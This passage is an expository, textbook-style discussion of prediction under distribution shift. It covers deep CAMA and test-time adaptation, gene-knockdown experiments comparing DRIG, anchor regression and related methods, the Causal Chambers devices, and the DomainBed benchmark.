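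In a simplified model of skin cancer, two inputs are causes of the disease and two are symptoms. In the target environment, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount $s$, but the other symptom's equation stays the same. A rule that uses only the causes has a risk of 1 for every $s$. Adding the stable symptom reduces the risk to 1/2. A rule that uses all four inputs has a risk of $1/3+s^2/9$, so it is the best of the three for shifts below about 1.22. For larger shifts, the rule that uses the causes and the stable symptom is best.

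The margin between these two rules is 0.83 at $s=3$ but only 0.02 at $s=1.3$. Telling them apart takes roughly 40 times as many target examples at $s=1.3$, although a wrong choice would also do much less harm. In simulations where the learner chose among eight subsets, four labelled examples were enough at large shifts but too few at medium shifts, where eight examples brought the risk much closer to that of the stable rule. Causal knowledge is therefore easiest to use when the shift is large, because the rules that do not transfer then have clearly higher error.

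The same model shows why doing well in one fixed target environment is a different goal from worst-case robustness. At $s=1$, the rule with all four inputs has a risk of 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the stable rule. A learner with labels from this environment should therefore not choose the stable rule, although it is still the right choice for a learner preparing for every possible $s$.

The difference is even larger in the two-input example. Suppose that $t=1$ and the target environment shifts $X_2$ by 5. The ordinary rule $X_1+1.8X_2$ is then too high by 4 on average, and its remaining error is $w$, with variance 0.36. If the learner knows that only the average has shifted, it can estimate this offset from one labelled example with a standard error of 0.6. Subtracting the estimate gives an expected risk of 0.72 with one example and 0.40 with ten. Both are below the causal predictor's risk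 of 1, and far below 103.6, the best possible guarantee without labels. But the correction is right only for this environment. Subtracting the exact offset would give the rule a risk of 16.36 on the original, unshifted data.

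## Experiments on shifted digits and a model that adapts at test time

In the last example, one labelled observation from the target environment was enough to correct a badly wrong rule. Labels are often missing when a model is in use, but every request for a prediction supplies an unlabelled input. Deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model) learns from these inputs. Zhang, Zhang and Li presented it in a NeurIPS paper, and the example of left-shifted and right-shifted digits came from the review of that paper. They chose every manipulation and could train on one and test on another, so their experiments separate the two goals more cleanly than data from real settings would.

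### Learning one shift at the expense of another

Zhang and colleagues first tested an ordinary network with four fully connected hidden layers. Compared with training only on centred digits, adding vertically shifted digits to the training set made the network better at classifying vertically shifted digits and worse at classifying horizontally shifted ones. Adding horizontal shifts had the reverse effect. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact accuracies.

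A network trained only on vertical shifts has never seen a horizontal one, so there was no reason to expect this training to help with horizontal shifts, and the experiment shows that it can even make the network worse at handling them. A wider network behaved the same way. In a convolutional network, training on vertical shifts clearly reduced accuracy on horizontal shifts, but training on horizontal shifts made little difference to accuracy on vertical ones. The harm therefore depends on the architecture and on which shift the network is trained on.

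### How deep CAMA works

The model has a variable for each of the three kinds of cause behind an image $X$: the digit $Y$, the fixed traits $Z$, such as writing style, and the manipulable factors $M$. It treats them as independent:

$$p(x,y,z,m)=p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x\mid y,z,m).$$

Three networks turn $Y$, $Z$ and $M$ into features, and a fourth merges the features to produce an image. For the digits, $Z$ consists of 64 numbers and $M$ of 32. None of these numbers has a meaning fixed in advance, so no entry of $M$ is set aside for horizontal position, for example. A fifth network estimates $M$ from the image alone, and a sixth estimates $Z$ from the image, the label and $M$.

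If all the training images are clean, the training procedure sets $M$ to zero and maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of each image with its label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x,y,m=0)}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid y,z,m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid x,y,m=0)}\right].$$

Here $q$ is the network's estimate of $Z$, and dividing by $q$ corrects for using an estimate. With $M$ fixed at zero, the model has to capture ordinary differences in handwriting through $Z$. If the training data also include manipulated images, the model estimates $M$ for those.

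An ordinary classifier maps an image directly to a label. Deep CAMA instead considers each of the ten digits in turn and computes how probable the image would be if that digit had produced it, given the estimated manipulation and several sampled values of $Z$. Bayes' rule turns these ten numbers into probabilities for the labels:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

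At test time the model can also update itself on unlabelled images. Let $L(x,y)$ be the lower bound for an image and label when $M$ is estimated. Since the label is unknown, the objective sums over all ten possibilities:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[L(x,y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\Big[\log\sum_{c}e^{L(x,y_c)}\Big].$$

The first term uses labelled clean images, so the user has to keep some training data. The update changes only the network that turns $M$ into features and the network that estimates $M$ from the image. Since a manipulation alters only $M$, the networks that represent the digit and the handwriting don't need to change.

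### Adapting to shifted digits

After training on clean digits alone, deep CAMA was only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertically shifted digits. Zhang and colleagues do not claim an advantage without adaptation. The training data included no value of $M$ other than zero, so the model could not learn how a manipulation changes an image. Adapting it to unlabelled digits with the same shift as the test digits clearly improved accuracy.

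The experiment most relevant to the two goals adapts the model to one shift and then tests it on the other. Adapting to horizontal shifts neither helped nor harmed accuracy on vertical shifts, where the curves with and without adaptation overlap. The paper describes this result as generalization to unseen shifts, but it is not evidence that the model learned a general notion of position from one axis and applied it to the other. The model still did better than the ordinary network, which lost accuracy on one shift by learning the other. When the model adapted to both shifts, it improved.

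In another experiment, the training data included shifted digits. Deep CAMA kept its accuracy on the shift that was absent from training, and adapting to that shift improved it further. When the model reconstructed shifted digits with $M$ set to zero, it drew the same digits in the centre of the frame, so it had separated position from identity using only the clean-or-manipulated flag.

By default the model adapted using half of the shifted test images, but 1% was enough for it to learn the vertical shift. If the percentage refers to MNIST's standard test set of 10,000, that is about 100 images. Such a small number is plausible because a shift that affects every digit in the same way is simple to learn, and most of the network stays fixed.

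### Deliberate attacks and natural images

Zhang and colleagues also tested two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within a bound. On MNIST, deep CAMA resisted both attacks much better than the ordinary network even without adaptation, and adaptation raised its accuracy under attack by another 20 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy on clean digits stayed the same.

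These gains call for more caution than the results on shifts. The attacks depend on the true label, so they fall outside the paper's definition of a manipulation, and its conclusion excludes them from what the model is designed for. In these experiments the model adapted to all of the attacked images. The paper also describes no attack designed to account for the adaptation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined a range of later defences that adapt at test time. Under careful evaluation, none was significantly better than a static defence, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

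Natural images were harder. Generative classifiers like deep CAMA reached less than 50% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so the experiment used only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.60% for a convolutional network. It was again more robust to the attacks, but adaptation typically added only 5 to 8 percentage points, and it failed against the strongest version of projected gradient descent.

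### Measurement data and the wrong causal graph

The second version of deep CAMA handles tables of measurements. It needs a causal graph that identifies the target's parents $A$, its children $X$, and the other causes of those children, called co-parents, $C$. In the earlier diabetes example, the blood sugar reading is a child and the make of the meter is a co-parent. Without further manipulation of the children, the model predicts with

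$$p(y\mid a,x,c)=\frac{p(y\mid a)\,p(x\mid y,c)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid a)\,p(x\mid y',c)}.$$

Changing a co-parent changes the children but neither factor in the numerator, so a model that has learned both factors perfectly is unaffected. Learning them perfectly includes learning them for co-parent values outside the training range. The guarantee therefore assumes a kind of extrapolation that Christiansen and colleagues showed cannot be assumed for any learner.

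The researchers found no real dataset with a known causal graph, so they generated 1,000 examples from their own equations and used 450 for training. As they shifted the co-parents further, the ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically, while deep CAMA's held up much better. Deep CAMA was also more robust when they shifted the children directly, and adaptation made it more robust still without reducing accuracy on clean data.

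They then gave the model a wrong graph. Labelling some children as co-parents reduced its accuracy, although it remained more accurate than the ordinary network as long as the errors were not too severe. In a harsher test, they swapped children with co-parents. Swapping one pair did little damage, but robustness became significantly worse as they swapped more. The model's advantage therefore comes partly from knowledge that the authors supplied. For real data, a user would have to get that knowledge from experts or from a search for causal structure, and the result of that search may be wrong.

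### Ignoring a change or working out what it was

IRM and the stable blanket protect a prediction by ignoring whatever varies, while Deep CAMA estimates what happened to the input and accounts for it. Ignoring a variable works from the first test input, but discards any useful information in the variable. Estimating the change keeps that information, but may attribute the change to the wrong cause.

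*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) analyses this risk in a model with a single input. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier separates them at zero. If both classes move up by 1, the average input becomes 1, and moving the threshold to 1 reduces the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If instead neither class moves but 75% of the inputs come from the upper class, the average input is also 1, but moving the threshold to 1 raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%.

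A learner that sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart. The full distribution of inputs would distinguish them, but other pairs of cases share the same input distribution and still require different responses. Jhawar and Wang prove that any rule for deciding whether to adapt is then wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two cases, however many unlabelled inputs it receives. Deep CAMA resolves such ambiguities by assuming that the manipulation is independent of the digit. Zhang and colleagues leave manipulations that depend on the class, such as moving only the sevens, to future work.

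Adaptation can also hurt when its assumption is correct, because the learner has to estimate the change from a finite batch. In the example where both classes move, adapting to $n$ inputs is worthwhile only if the shift exceeds a critical size of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $\pm\mu$ are the class means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With the numbers above, this is 0.45 for 25 inputs and 0.22 for 100. For smaller shifts, the error in the estimate costs more than the shift itself.

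### Is the manipulation still unseen?

Once deep CAMA has adapted to a manipulation, that manipulation is unseen only in that it was absent from training. The model has adapted using unlabelled examples of it before making the predictions that are scored. The authors accepted this in their reply to the reviewers. They said that the model has to adapt whenever a new manipulation appears, and did not claim that it is robust to every manipulation straight after training. Their result concerns how quickly a model recovers from a manipulation, which is different from how well it withstands one on first contact.

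Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, make this property precise. Their *recovery complexity* is the number of steps after a shift until the model's excess error stays below a chosen level with a chosen probability. The comparison is with the best model that the unlabelled objective could lead to, which may still be a poor one. Their analysis requires that updates which improve the unlabelled objective also tend to reduce the true error. It also shows why a stream of similar images, such as consecutive video frames, slows recovery. In their bound, a batch of $B$ dependent inputs is worth only

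$$\frac{B}{1+4\sqrt{\varrho}/(1-\sqrt{\varrho})}$$

independent ones, where $\varrho$ measures how slowly the dependence fades. With $\varrho=0.25$, 100 images count as 20.

Whether recovery is good enough depends on the use. If somebody knocks a factory camera out of position, a hundred poor predictions may be acceptable while the model adapts. If an applicant falsifies a single form, the model has no batch of similar forms to adapt to, so its first prediction has to be right.

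### The reviewers' objections

One NeurIPS reviewer considered deep CAMA a variant of the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), an existing type of model, and doubted that separating $M$ from $Z$ was necessary for robustness. The reviewer also thought an ordinary network was too weak a baseline. The authors replied that the causal definition of manipulations, the version for measurement data and the adaptation method were contributions in their own right. They added comparisons with a CVAE and with the deep variational information bottleneck, another model with hidden variables. Both were much less robust than deep CAMA to projected gradient descent, but almost as robust to vertical shifts as deep CAMA was before adaptation.

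The reviewer was not persuaded and suggested applying the adaptation method to these two models as well. That would have been the right experiment, because deep CAMA's large gains on shifts come from adaptation. A comparison with unadapted baselines cannot show whether those gains depend on its causal structure or whether updating any similar model on the shifted images would produce them. The published appendix includes the two baselines but describes no adapted version of either.

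Another reviewer pointed out that an ordinary network trained on both vertical and horizontal shifts would probably withstand both. The authors agreed that both kinds of model can handle manipulations they have trained on, and said that deep CAMA's advantage is in handling those it has not. A third reviewer expected modern object detectors to have little trouble with shifted digits, because their design tolerates changes of position. The authors accepted this, but argued that a design protects only against the manipulations its designers had in mind. The results for their convolutional network partly support this argument, since training on vertical shifts still lowered its accuracy on horizontal ones. However, a network with broad pretraining, like those of Biscione and Bowers, would have been a more demanding baseline.

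Reviewers also criticized the toy datasets. The poor results on CIFAR-10 suggested that generative classifiers might not scale, but they have since done so. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) builds classifiers from diffusion models for images and from autoregressive models for text, and finds that they consistently do better under distribution shift than classifiers that map inputs directly to labels. The paper suggests that this is because a generative classifier has to model the whole input and cannot rely on one convenient feature. These classifiers can be built without knowing which correlations are misleading. The result supports deep CAMA's use of Bayes' rule, but not its separation of $M$ from $Z$ or its adaptation step.

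### Updating large models on unlabelled data

One reviewer hoped that adaptation at test time would become more common, and it has. Most later methods don't use a causal graph and start from an ordinary pretrained classifier, usually without access to its training data. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, adjusts the network's normalization layers to make its predictions on the test inputs more confident. Adaptation is needed because a classifier's accuracy can drop sharply when images are distorted. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites a fall from 76.1% to 18% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions.

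*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods on CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with text. The table gives average accuracies for the unadapted model and the method that did best on each kind of data. The natural shifts include sketches and unusual photographs of ImageNet's classes, and the specialized datasets cover subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images.

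| Method | What changes at test time | Natural shifts | Specialized datasets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | offsets to the classes' text representations | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | a running estimate of class frequencies | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | normalization layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Adaptation helps in every row, but DeYO's gain of 9.5 points on corruptions shrinks to less than one point on natural shifts. A user who does not know which kind of shift to expect therefore cannot choose the best method in advance. A poor choice can also severely reduce accuracy, which fell below 5% on corruptions with two of the other methods.

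Zhang and colleagues left to future work the setting in which new manipulations arrive one after another. This is now a field of its own, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) surveys dozens of methods published since 2022. Stability remains a problem. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results for Tent adapting a vision transformer to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence. Tent reduced the error from 66.0% to 58.6% on the first corruption and from 66.8% to 54.0% on the second, but by the sixth the error was 99.7%, and it stayed there. The average over all 15 was 87.1%, compared with 60.2% for the model without adaptation. CoTTA, the method that introduced the continual setting, averaged 89.3%.

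Huang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompts. It worked when they reset the model after every image, but without resets its accuracy fell to about 3%. They attribute this to early mistakes that enter the model's parameters and then reinforce themselves. Deep CAMA guards against this by continuing to use labelled clean images and leaving most of its networks fixed, but its experiments did not include a sequence of manipulations.

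The order of the inputs can change which option is best. Jhawar and Wang compared four adaptation methods and no adaptation on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. In 157 of 270 pairs of tests, the best option changed when they presented the same images in a correlated order instead of a random one. Not adapting was best in about half of their test situations on this dataset. Time limits also change the ranking. In tests by Sreeram and colleagues, the method that was most often the most accurate without a time limit lost 211 of 240 comparisons with a limit.

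Published gains may also be larger than users will see, because users without test labels cannot use them to tune a method. Cygert and Sójka (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, chose each method's settings without test labels and found that some recent methods did worse than older ones. Only selection strategies with some supervision, such as a few labelled test examples or access to pretraining data, worked consistently.

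Results in medical applications are similar. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, tested 20 adaptation methods on outlining organs and lesions in seven types of medical image. No method was best throughout, and several became much worse when hospitals and devices differed strongly. For recordings of brain activity, *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports inconsistent gains and frequent losses compared with no adaptation. Methods that update the model by gradient steps were more likely to reduce performance than those that do not.

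### Undoing the change in a single image

Another method is closer to deep CAMA's idea of working out what happened to the input, but it does not change the classifier. It tries many transformations of the test image, selects the result that looks most typical, and classifies that. It needs only one image, so it can respond to a manipulation from the first example.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion to judge which version of an image is most typical. For three-dimensional objects seen from the most difficult viewpoints, accuracy rose from 12% to 62%. CLIP gained an average of 9.9 points on images with shifted colours and 4.1 points on images with altered contrast. *Test-Time Modification* (2025) uses image generators to make pictures taken in different weather or at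 different times of day resemble the model's training images, and reports significant improvements in classification, object detection and segmentation. Both methods rely on models trained on very large image collections to judge what is typical, and those collections may include manipulations that were absent from the classifier's training data.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on MNIST digits with random rotation, shear and scaling. The method measures how typical an image is by its distance from the training data in the classifier's own features. It classified 89.8% of the transformed digits correctly without retraining. A network trained on the same transformations reached 98.7%, so retraining is still preferable when the manipulation is known and retraining is possible. Searching for a transformation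 also reduced accuracy on images that needed none, to 95.1% on the original digits compared with 99.2% for the retrained network. Transforming only images that looked atypical to begin with recovered most of this kind of loss.

The search has to include the right kind of transformation. Lindner and colleagues assume that the user specifies in advance a set of transformations that includes any the image may have undergone, and they tune the method on images transformed in the same ways. The method can therefore find a rotation angle that nobody anticipated, but a search over rotations would not correct a change of colour. Singhal and colleagues cover more types of change but leave open how a system could automatically choose which types to search.

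## Laboratory data with real interventions

In the deep CAMA experiments, researchers altered images and tables on a computer. Biologists can intervene on living cells, and the technique *Perturb-seq* does this on a large scale. It uses the gene-targeting tool CRISPR to suppress one chosen gene in a cell, then measures the activity, or *expression*, of many genes in the same cell. Replogle and colleagues published such measurements for millions of human cells in 2022, and all the gene experiments below use their data.

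Each suppressed gene defines an environment, and untreated cells supply the reference environment that methods such as DRIG need. The experimenter knows which gene each intervention targeted and can keep some interventions out of training, whereas records from several hospitals seldom show what differs between them. Real cells also may not fit a method's assumptions. In a simulation, the researchers who propose a method usually write the equations themselves, often choosing linear ones that suit it.

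The variant of CRISPR used here lowers a gene's expression without deleting the gene, so *knockdown* is a more accurate word for these interventions than *knockout*, which some papers use.

### One knockdown in training, others at test

Kostin and colleagues used K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. They selected 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted the expression of each from the expression levels of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set contained 10,691 untreated cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been knocked down. There were three such sets for each target gene, or 84 in total.

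The test cells had either the knockdown seen in training or a knockdown of one of the other two input genes, with unseen knockdowns making up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells. The unseen knockdowns are new in direction but not in type, since they use the same technique.

The comparison included ordinary least squares, invariant causal prediction, anchor regression and DRIG, which both penalize errors that differ between environments, and the worst-case estimator, which also limits the weight on directions that did not vary in training. Kostin and colleagues plot the errors as curves and describe the ranking in words:

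- With no unseen knockdowns, anchor regression and DRIG did best.
- With any share of unseen knockdowns, both did worse than least squares, and the worst-case estimator did best. Its lead over them grew with that share.
- As the test shifts became stronger, the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose significantly, while those of the worst-case estimator stayed fairly stable.

They do not comment separately on invariant causal prediction.

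It may seem odd that a robust method can do worse than least squares, but a small invented model reproduces the ranking. Suppose a hidden state $H$ of the cell influences two input genes and the target, and neither input affects the target:

$$X_1=H+n_1,\qquad X_2=H+n_2,\qquad Y=H+u.$$

All four sources of variation are independent with variance 1. Least squares gives each input a weight of 1/3. If the training data include a knockdown that shifts $X_1$, anchor regression with a large $\gamma$ reduces the weight on $X_1$ to almost zero. The weight on $X_2$ rises to 1/2 because it is now the only source of information about $H$. The predictions become less sensitive to shifts of $X_1$ but more sensitive to shifts of $X_2$. If the user expects strong shifts of both inputs, the worst-case estimator ignores both.

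| Rule | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Risk if $X_1$ shifts by 3 (seen) | Risk if $X_2$ shifts by 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1/3, 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Anchor regression, large $\gamma$ | 0, 1/2 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Worst-case estimator, strong shifts | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

It is uncertain whether this happened in the gene data, but its inputs are probably correlated with one another, because each correlates strongly with the same target.

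The worst-case estimator also benefited from its settings, because Kostin and colleagues configured it for shifts in every direction, and the tests with unseen knockdowns contained such shifts. Having only three inputs helped too. If each knockdown moved only its own gene, training would cover one direction out of three. With hundreds of inputs and one knockdown, nearly every direction would be new, and an estimator that guarded against all of them would have little left to predict with.

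The experiment's labels "unseen" and "weak" are both approximate. "Unseen" refers to the gene that the experimenter targeted, but suppressing one gene can change the expression of others, so a new knockdown may partly move the data in a familiar direction. For a weak shift, the researchers kept only the knockdown cells whose expression of the suppressed gene was closest to the untreated average, rather than varying the strength of the intervention. Those cells may differ from the rest in other ways too.

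### Ten knockdowns in training, hidden genes at test

Shen and colleagues used a different cell line, RPE1, and gave the methods more varied training data. They took the ten genes with the highest expression, made one the target and used the other nine as inputs. The training data contained 11,485 untreated cells and ten interventional environments, one for each gene, with roughly 100 to 500 cells each. The test environments were knockdowns of other genes. Since the predictor never receives the expression of those genes, the interventions act on hidden variables, which DRIG's theory allows.

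From hundreds of such knockdowns, Shen and colleagues tested on the 50 for which least squares, fitted to untreated cells, had the largest error. DRIG's worst error in these environments fell as its strength parameter $\gamma$ increased, but changed little once $\gamma$ exceeded 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern but generally had larger errors, which suggests that the knockdowns changed the variances as well as the means. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest error among the training environments, did worse than both.

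The 50 test environments are hard cases, so they favour strong protection, meaning a large $\gamma$. Shen and colleagues found that as $\gamma$ increased, the error fell steadily for some knockdowns, fell and then rose for others, and rose from the start for a third group. This third group probably contains knockdowns that barely disturb the ten genes. A user who expects mostly mild changes would therefore want a smaller $\gamma$ than the one that works best on these test cases.

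DRIG beat least squares on unseen interventions here but lost to it in the results of Kostin and colleagues. These findings do not contradict each other. Training here included a knockdown of every input gene, so the training environments may already have shifted the data in all the directions that matter. Knocking down an eleventh gene, though a new intervention, would then cause a similar kind of shift.

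Shen and colleagues chose the target gene because knocking it down hardly changed the variances of the other nine genes, which suggests that it does not influence them. If so, none of the inputs is an effect of the target, and the experiment does not test what happens when a predictor relies on such effects and an intervention then changes them.

Shen and colleagues also tried two versions of DRIG that use data from the test environments. One chooses $\gamma$ and the weight of each training environment so that the set of shifts it protects against matches the test data. The other replaces $\gamma$ with a matrix of parameters and sets most of them from unlabelled test cells. For this comparison, they pooled the 50 test environments into one. With fairly few labelled cells, both versions predicted better than every method that used only training data. The matrix version also predicted better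 than least squares fitted to the labelled test cells, though by less as the number of labels grew.

### How many interventions are enough

Yang and colleagues repeated this set-up with zero to ten training interventions to find out how much the number matters. For each number, they drew the interventions at random 20 times, and they kept each training set at about 5,000 cells. The comparison included their own synthetic-environment method, which needs no interventions and penalizes rules whose typical error depends on the predicted value. It also included a method that adds this penalty to DRIG. All the predictors were linear. The table gives the largest mean squared error over the 50 test environments, averaged over the 20 draws.

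| Training knockdowns | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 1.034 | 0.892 | 0.828 | 0.729 | 0.702 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

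With only untreated cells, the synthetic-environment method reduced the worst error by a third compared with least squares. Adding knockdowns hardly improved it, whereas DRIG depended on them and overtook it somewhere between three and five knockdowns. Even least squares improved considerably with more interventions.

The combined method had the lowest average in every row where it applies, but its advantage was often small. With one knockdown it was 0.010 better than synthetic environments alone, and with ten it was 0.011 better than DRIG. Its largest advantage over the better component was 0.052, with three knockdowns. In a simulation where the environments moved the misleading input only slightly, synthetic environments had a worst error of 4.11 with or without DRIG, compared with 12.68 for DRIG alone.

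These numbers are optimistic because, for every draw, Yang and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and reported the one with the lowest worst error on the 50 test environments. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in practice. The selection also affects the comparison between methods. The settings for DRIG and anchor regression included $\gamma=1$, at which both reduce to pooled least squares, so neither could do noticeably worse than least squares. Kostin and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 50, and in their experiment both methods did worse. For the combined method, Yang and colleagues chose among nine pairs of settings and also chose when to stop training, while DRIG had six settings. This wider choice could easily produce a difference of 0.011.

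For the synthetic-environment method without interventions, the best penalty weight was always at or near the top of the range. Raising that upper limit tenfold changed the error only from 0.741 to 0.740, so the result does not depend on the exact value. But a user with only untreated cells would have no test errors with which to confirm that such a heavy penalty was right.

One of the ten training knockdowns suppresses the target gene itself, which may violate the method's assumption that the target's equation stays the same. Yang and colleagues kept this knockdown so that their data would match those of Shen and colleagues, and they describe the experiment as a stress test.

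### Changing the measuring instruments

A knockdown lowers the expression of one gene, so the gene experiments do not test changes like a hospital replacing a scanner, which may alter many measurements at once although the patients stay the same. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two devices that can produce such changes. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizing filters, light sensors and a camera, and the other is a wind tunnel with two fans, an adjustable hatch and several barometers. A computer can set the lights, fans and filters, as well as properties of the sensors, such as exposure time. The physics is well understood, so the researchers can provide a causal graph and check it with randomized experiments.

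They report three prediction tasks in which the test interventions were absent from training. The simplest is to predict the infrared reading of the light sensor in front of the filters. They fitted linear models, each using a different set of inputs, to 100 measurements and tested them on 1,000 measurements from each intervention. Some of these interventions are manipulations in the strict sense. Rotating a filter, for example, can change the readings of sensors behind it but not the reading the model has to predict.

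The model that used only the causal parents (the red, green and blue settings of the lamp) was the most stable across all the interventions. Models with additional sensor readings were more accurate on the training distribution but did worse when an intervention affected those readings. These real measurements confirm what the theory of invariance predicts. However, Gamella and colleagues supplied the causal parents themselves and trained each model in a single environment. The experiment therefore supports the use of causal parents but does not test whether IRM, anchor regression or DRIG could find a stable rule from several environments.

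Their comparison includes a baseline that always predicts the training average. Its error stayed constant except when an intervention changed the lamp colours, and with them the target. The gene-expression comparisons have no such baseline, though it would be informative there. A method that becomes robust by ignoring most of its inputs comes close to predicting a constant, so a stable error alone does not show that its predictions are useful.

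The other two tasks used neural networks, which Gamella and colleagues trained 16 times each from different random starting points. A convolutional network had to infer the lamp's colour settings from camera images, and its accuracy fell when the researchers changed the filters, the camera settings or the range of colours. Another network had to infer the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from 50 successive pressure measurements taken after a short burst from the intake fan. It trained on 4,000 of these pressure curves, recorded with the barometer combining four readings into each measurement. The network failed when the barometer combined eight readings instead, although this made the barometer more precise and changed the curves only very slightly.

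The chambers are much simpler than a cell or a hospital, and Gamella and colleagues warn that success on them may not carry over to more complex systems. They recommend the chambers as a basic check, since a method that fails on them may also fail elsewhere. The chambers can also expose weaknesses that simulations miss. In a separate task, a program for discovering equations recovered the law governing the polarizing filters in every run on simulated data. On real measurements from the light tunnel, the equation it returned depended strongly on its random starting point.

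## Benchmarks that hold out an environment, and records from real populations

Researchers do not choose the interventions in data collected outside the laboratory, such as chest X-rays from four hospitals. The standard test is to train a model on all but one of the environments, in this case hospitals, and measure its accuracy on the one left out. Researchers repeat this for each environment and average the results. They call the task *domain generalization*.

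The average estimates how well a training method would do in one more environment of a familiar kind, such as a fifth hospital. It therefore estimates the average risk over environments rather than the worst case, and it is based on very few environments. More X-rays from the same four hospitals would make each test more precise, but there would still be only four tests. A method that fails in one hospital out of ten would have about a 66% chance of passing all four.

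The hidden environment may also be much like the others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) trained classifiers on digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, hiding one angle at a time. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 99% for each of the four middle angles, 95.6% at 0 degrees and 96.7% at 75. For each middle angle, the training digits included both smaller and larger rotations. The two end angles were only 15 degrees outside the training range. The 98% average does not measure accuracy on upside-down digits, or on digits that somebody has moved or recoloured.

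### DomainBed

The rotated digits belong to DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Its first release had nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Besides ERM and IRM, the algorithms included CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the learned features similar across training environments, and MMD, which does the same for their whole distribution. Two of the datasets contain digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other, and the rest contain photographs and drawings. PACS shows the same kinds of objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For every algorithm and hidden environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

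They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The table gives average accuracies in the hidden environments, in per cent.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
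| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. ERM also did better than all previously published results on these datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and do not rule out that other methods could improve on ERM given the same care.

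The coloured digits are the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes how the image relates to the label. In the other six, it changes which images occur but probably not the right label for a given image. This is close to covariate shift, under which Ahuja and colleagues showed that ERM and IRM reach the same solution, so IRM had little to offer on most of DomainBed. IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points on the coloured digits, but only when the settings were chosen using data from the test environment. If colour predicts the label in every training environment, data from those environments give no reason to prefer a setting that makes the network ignore colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the test environment a valid basis for choosing settings, and they regard an algorithm as incomplete if it has no rule for choosing them.

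Averaging also hides the most important result on the coloured digits. A classifier that scores 73% in two environments and 10% in the third averages 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this kind of pattern, with standard methods failing only in the environment with reversed colours. Adding an environment where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time did not remove the failure, but adding one with 20% agreement brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one, because the training data then included a reversal like the one in the test.

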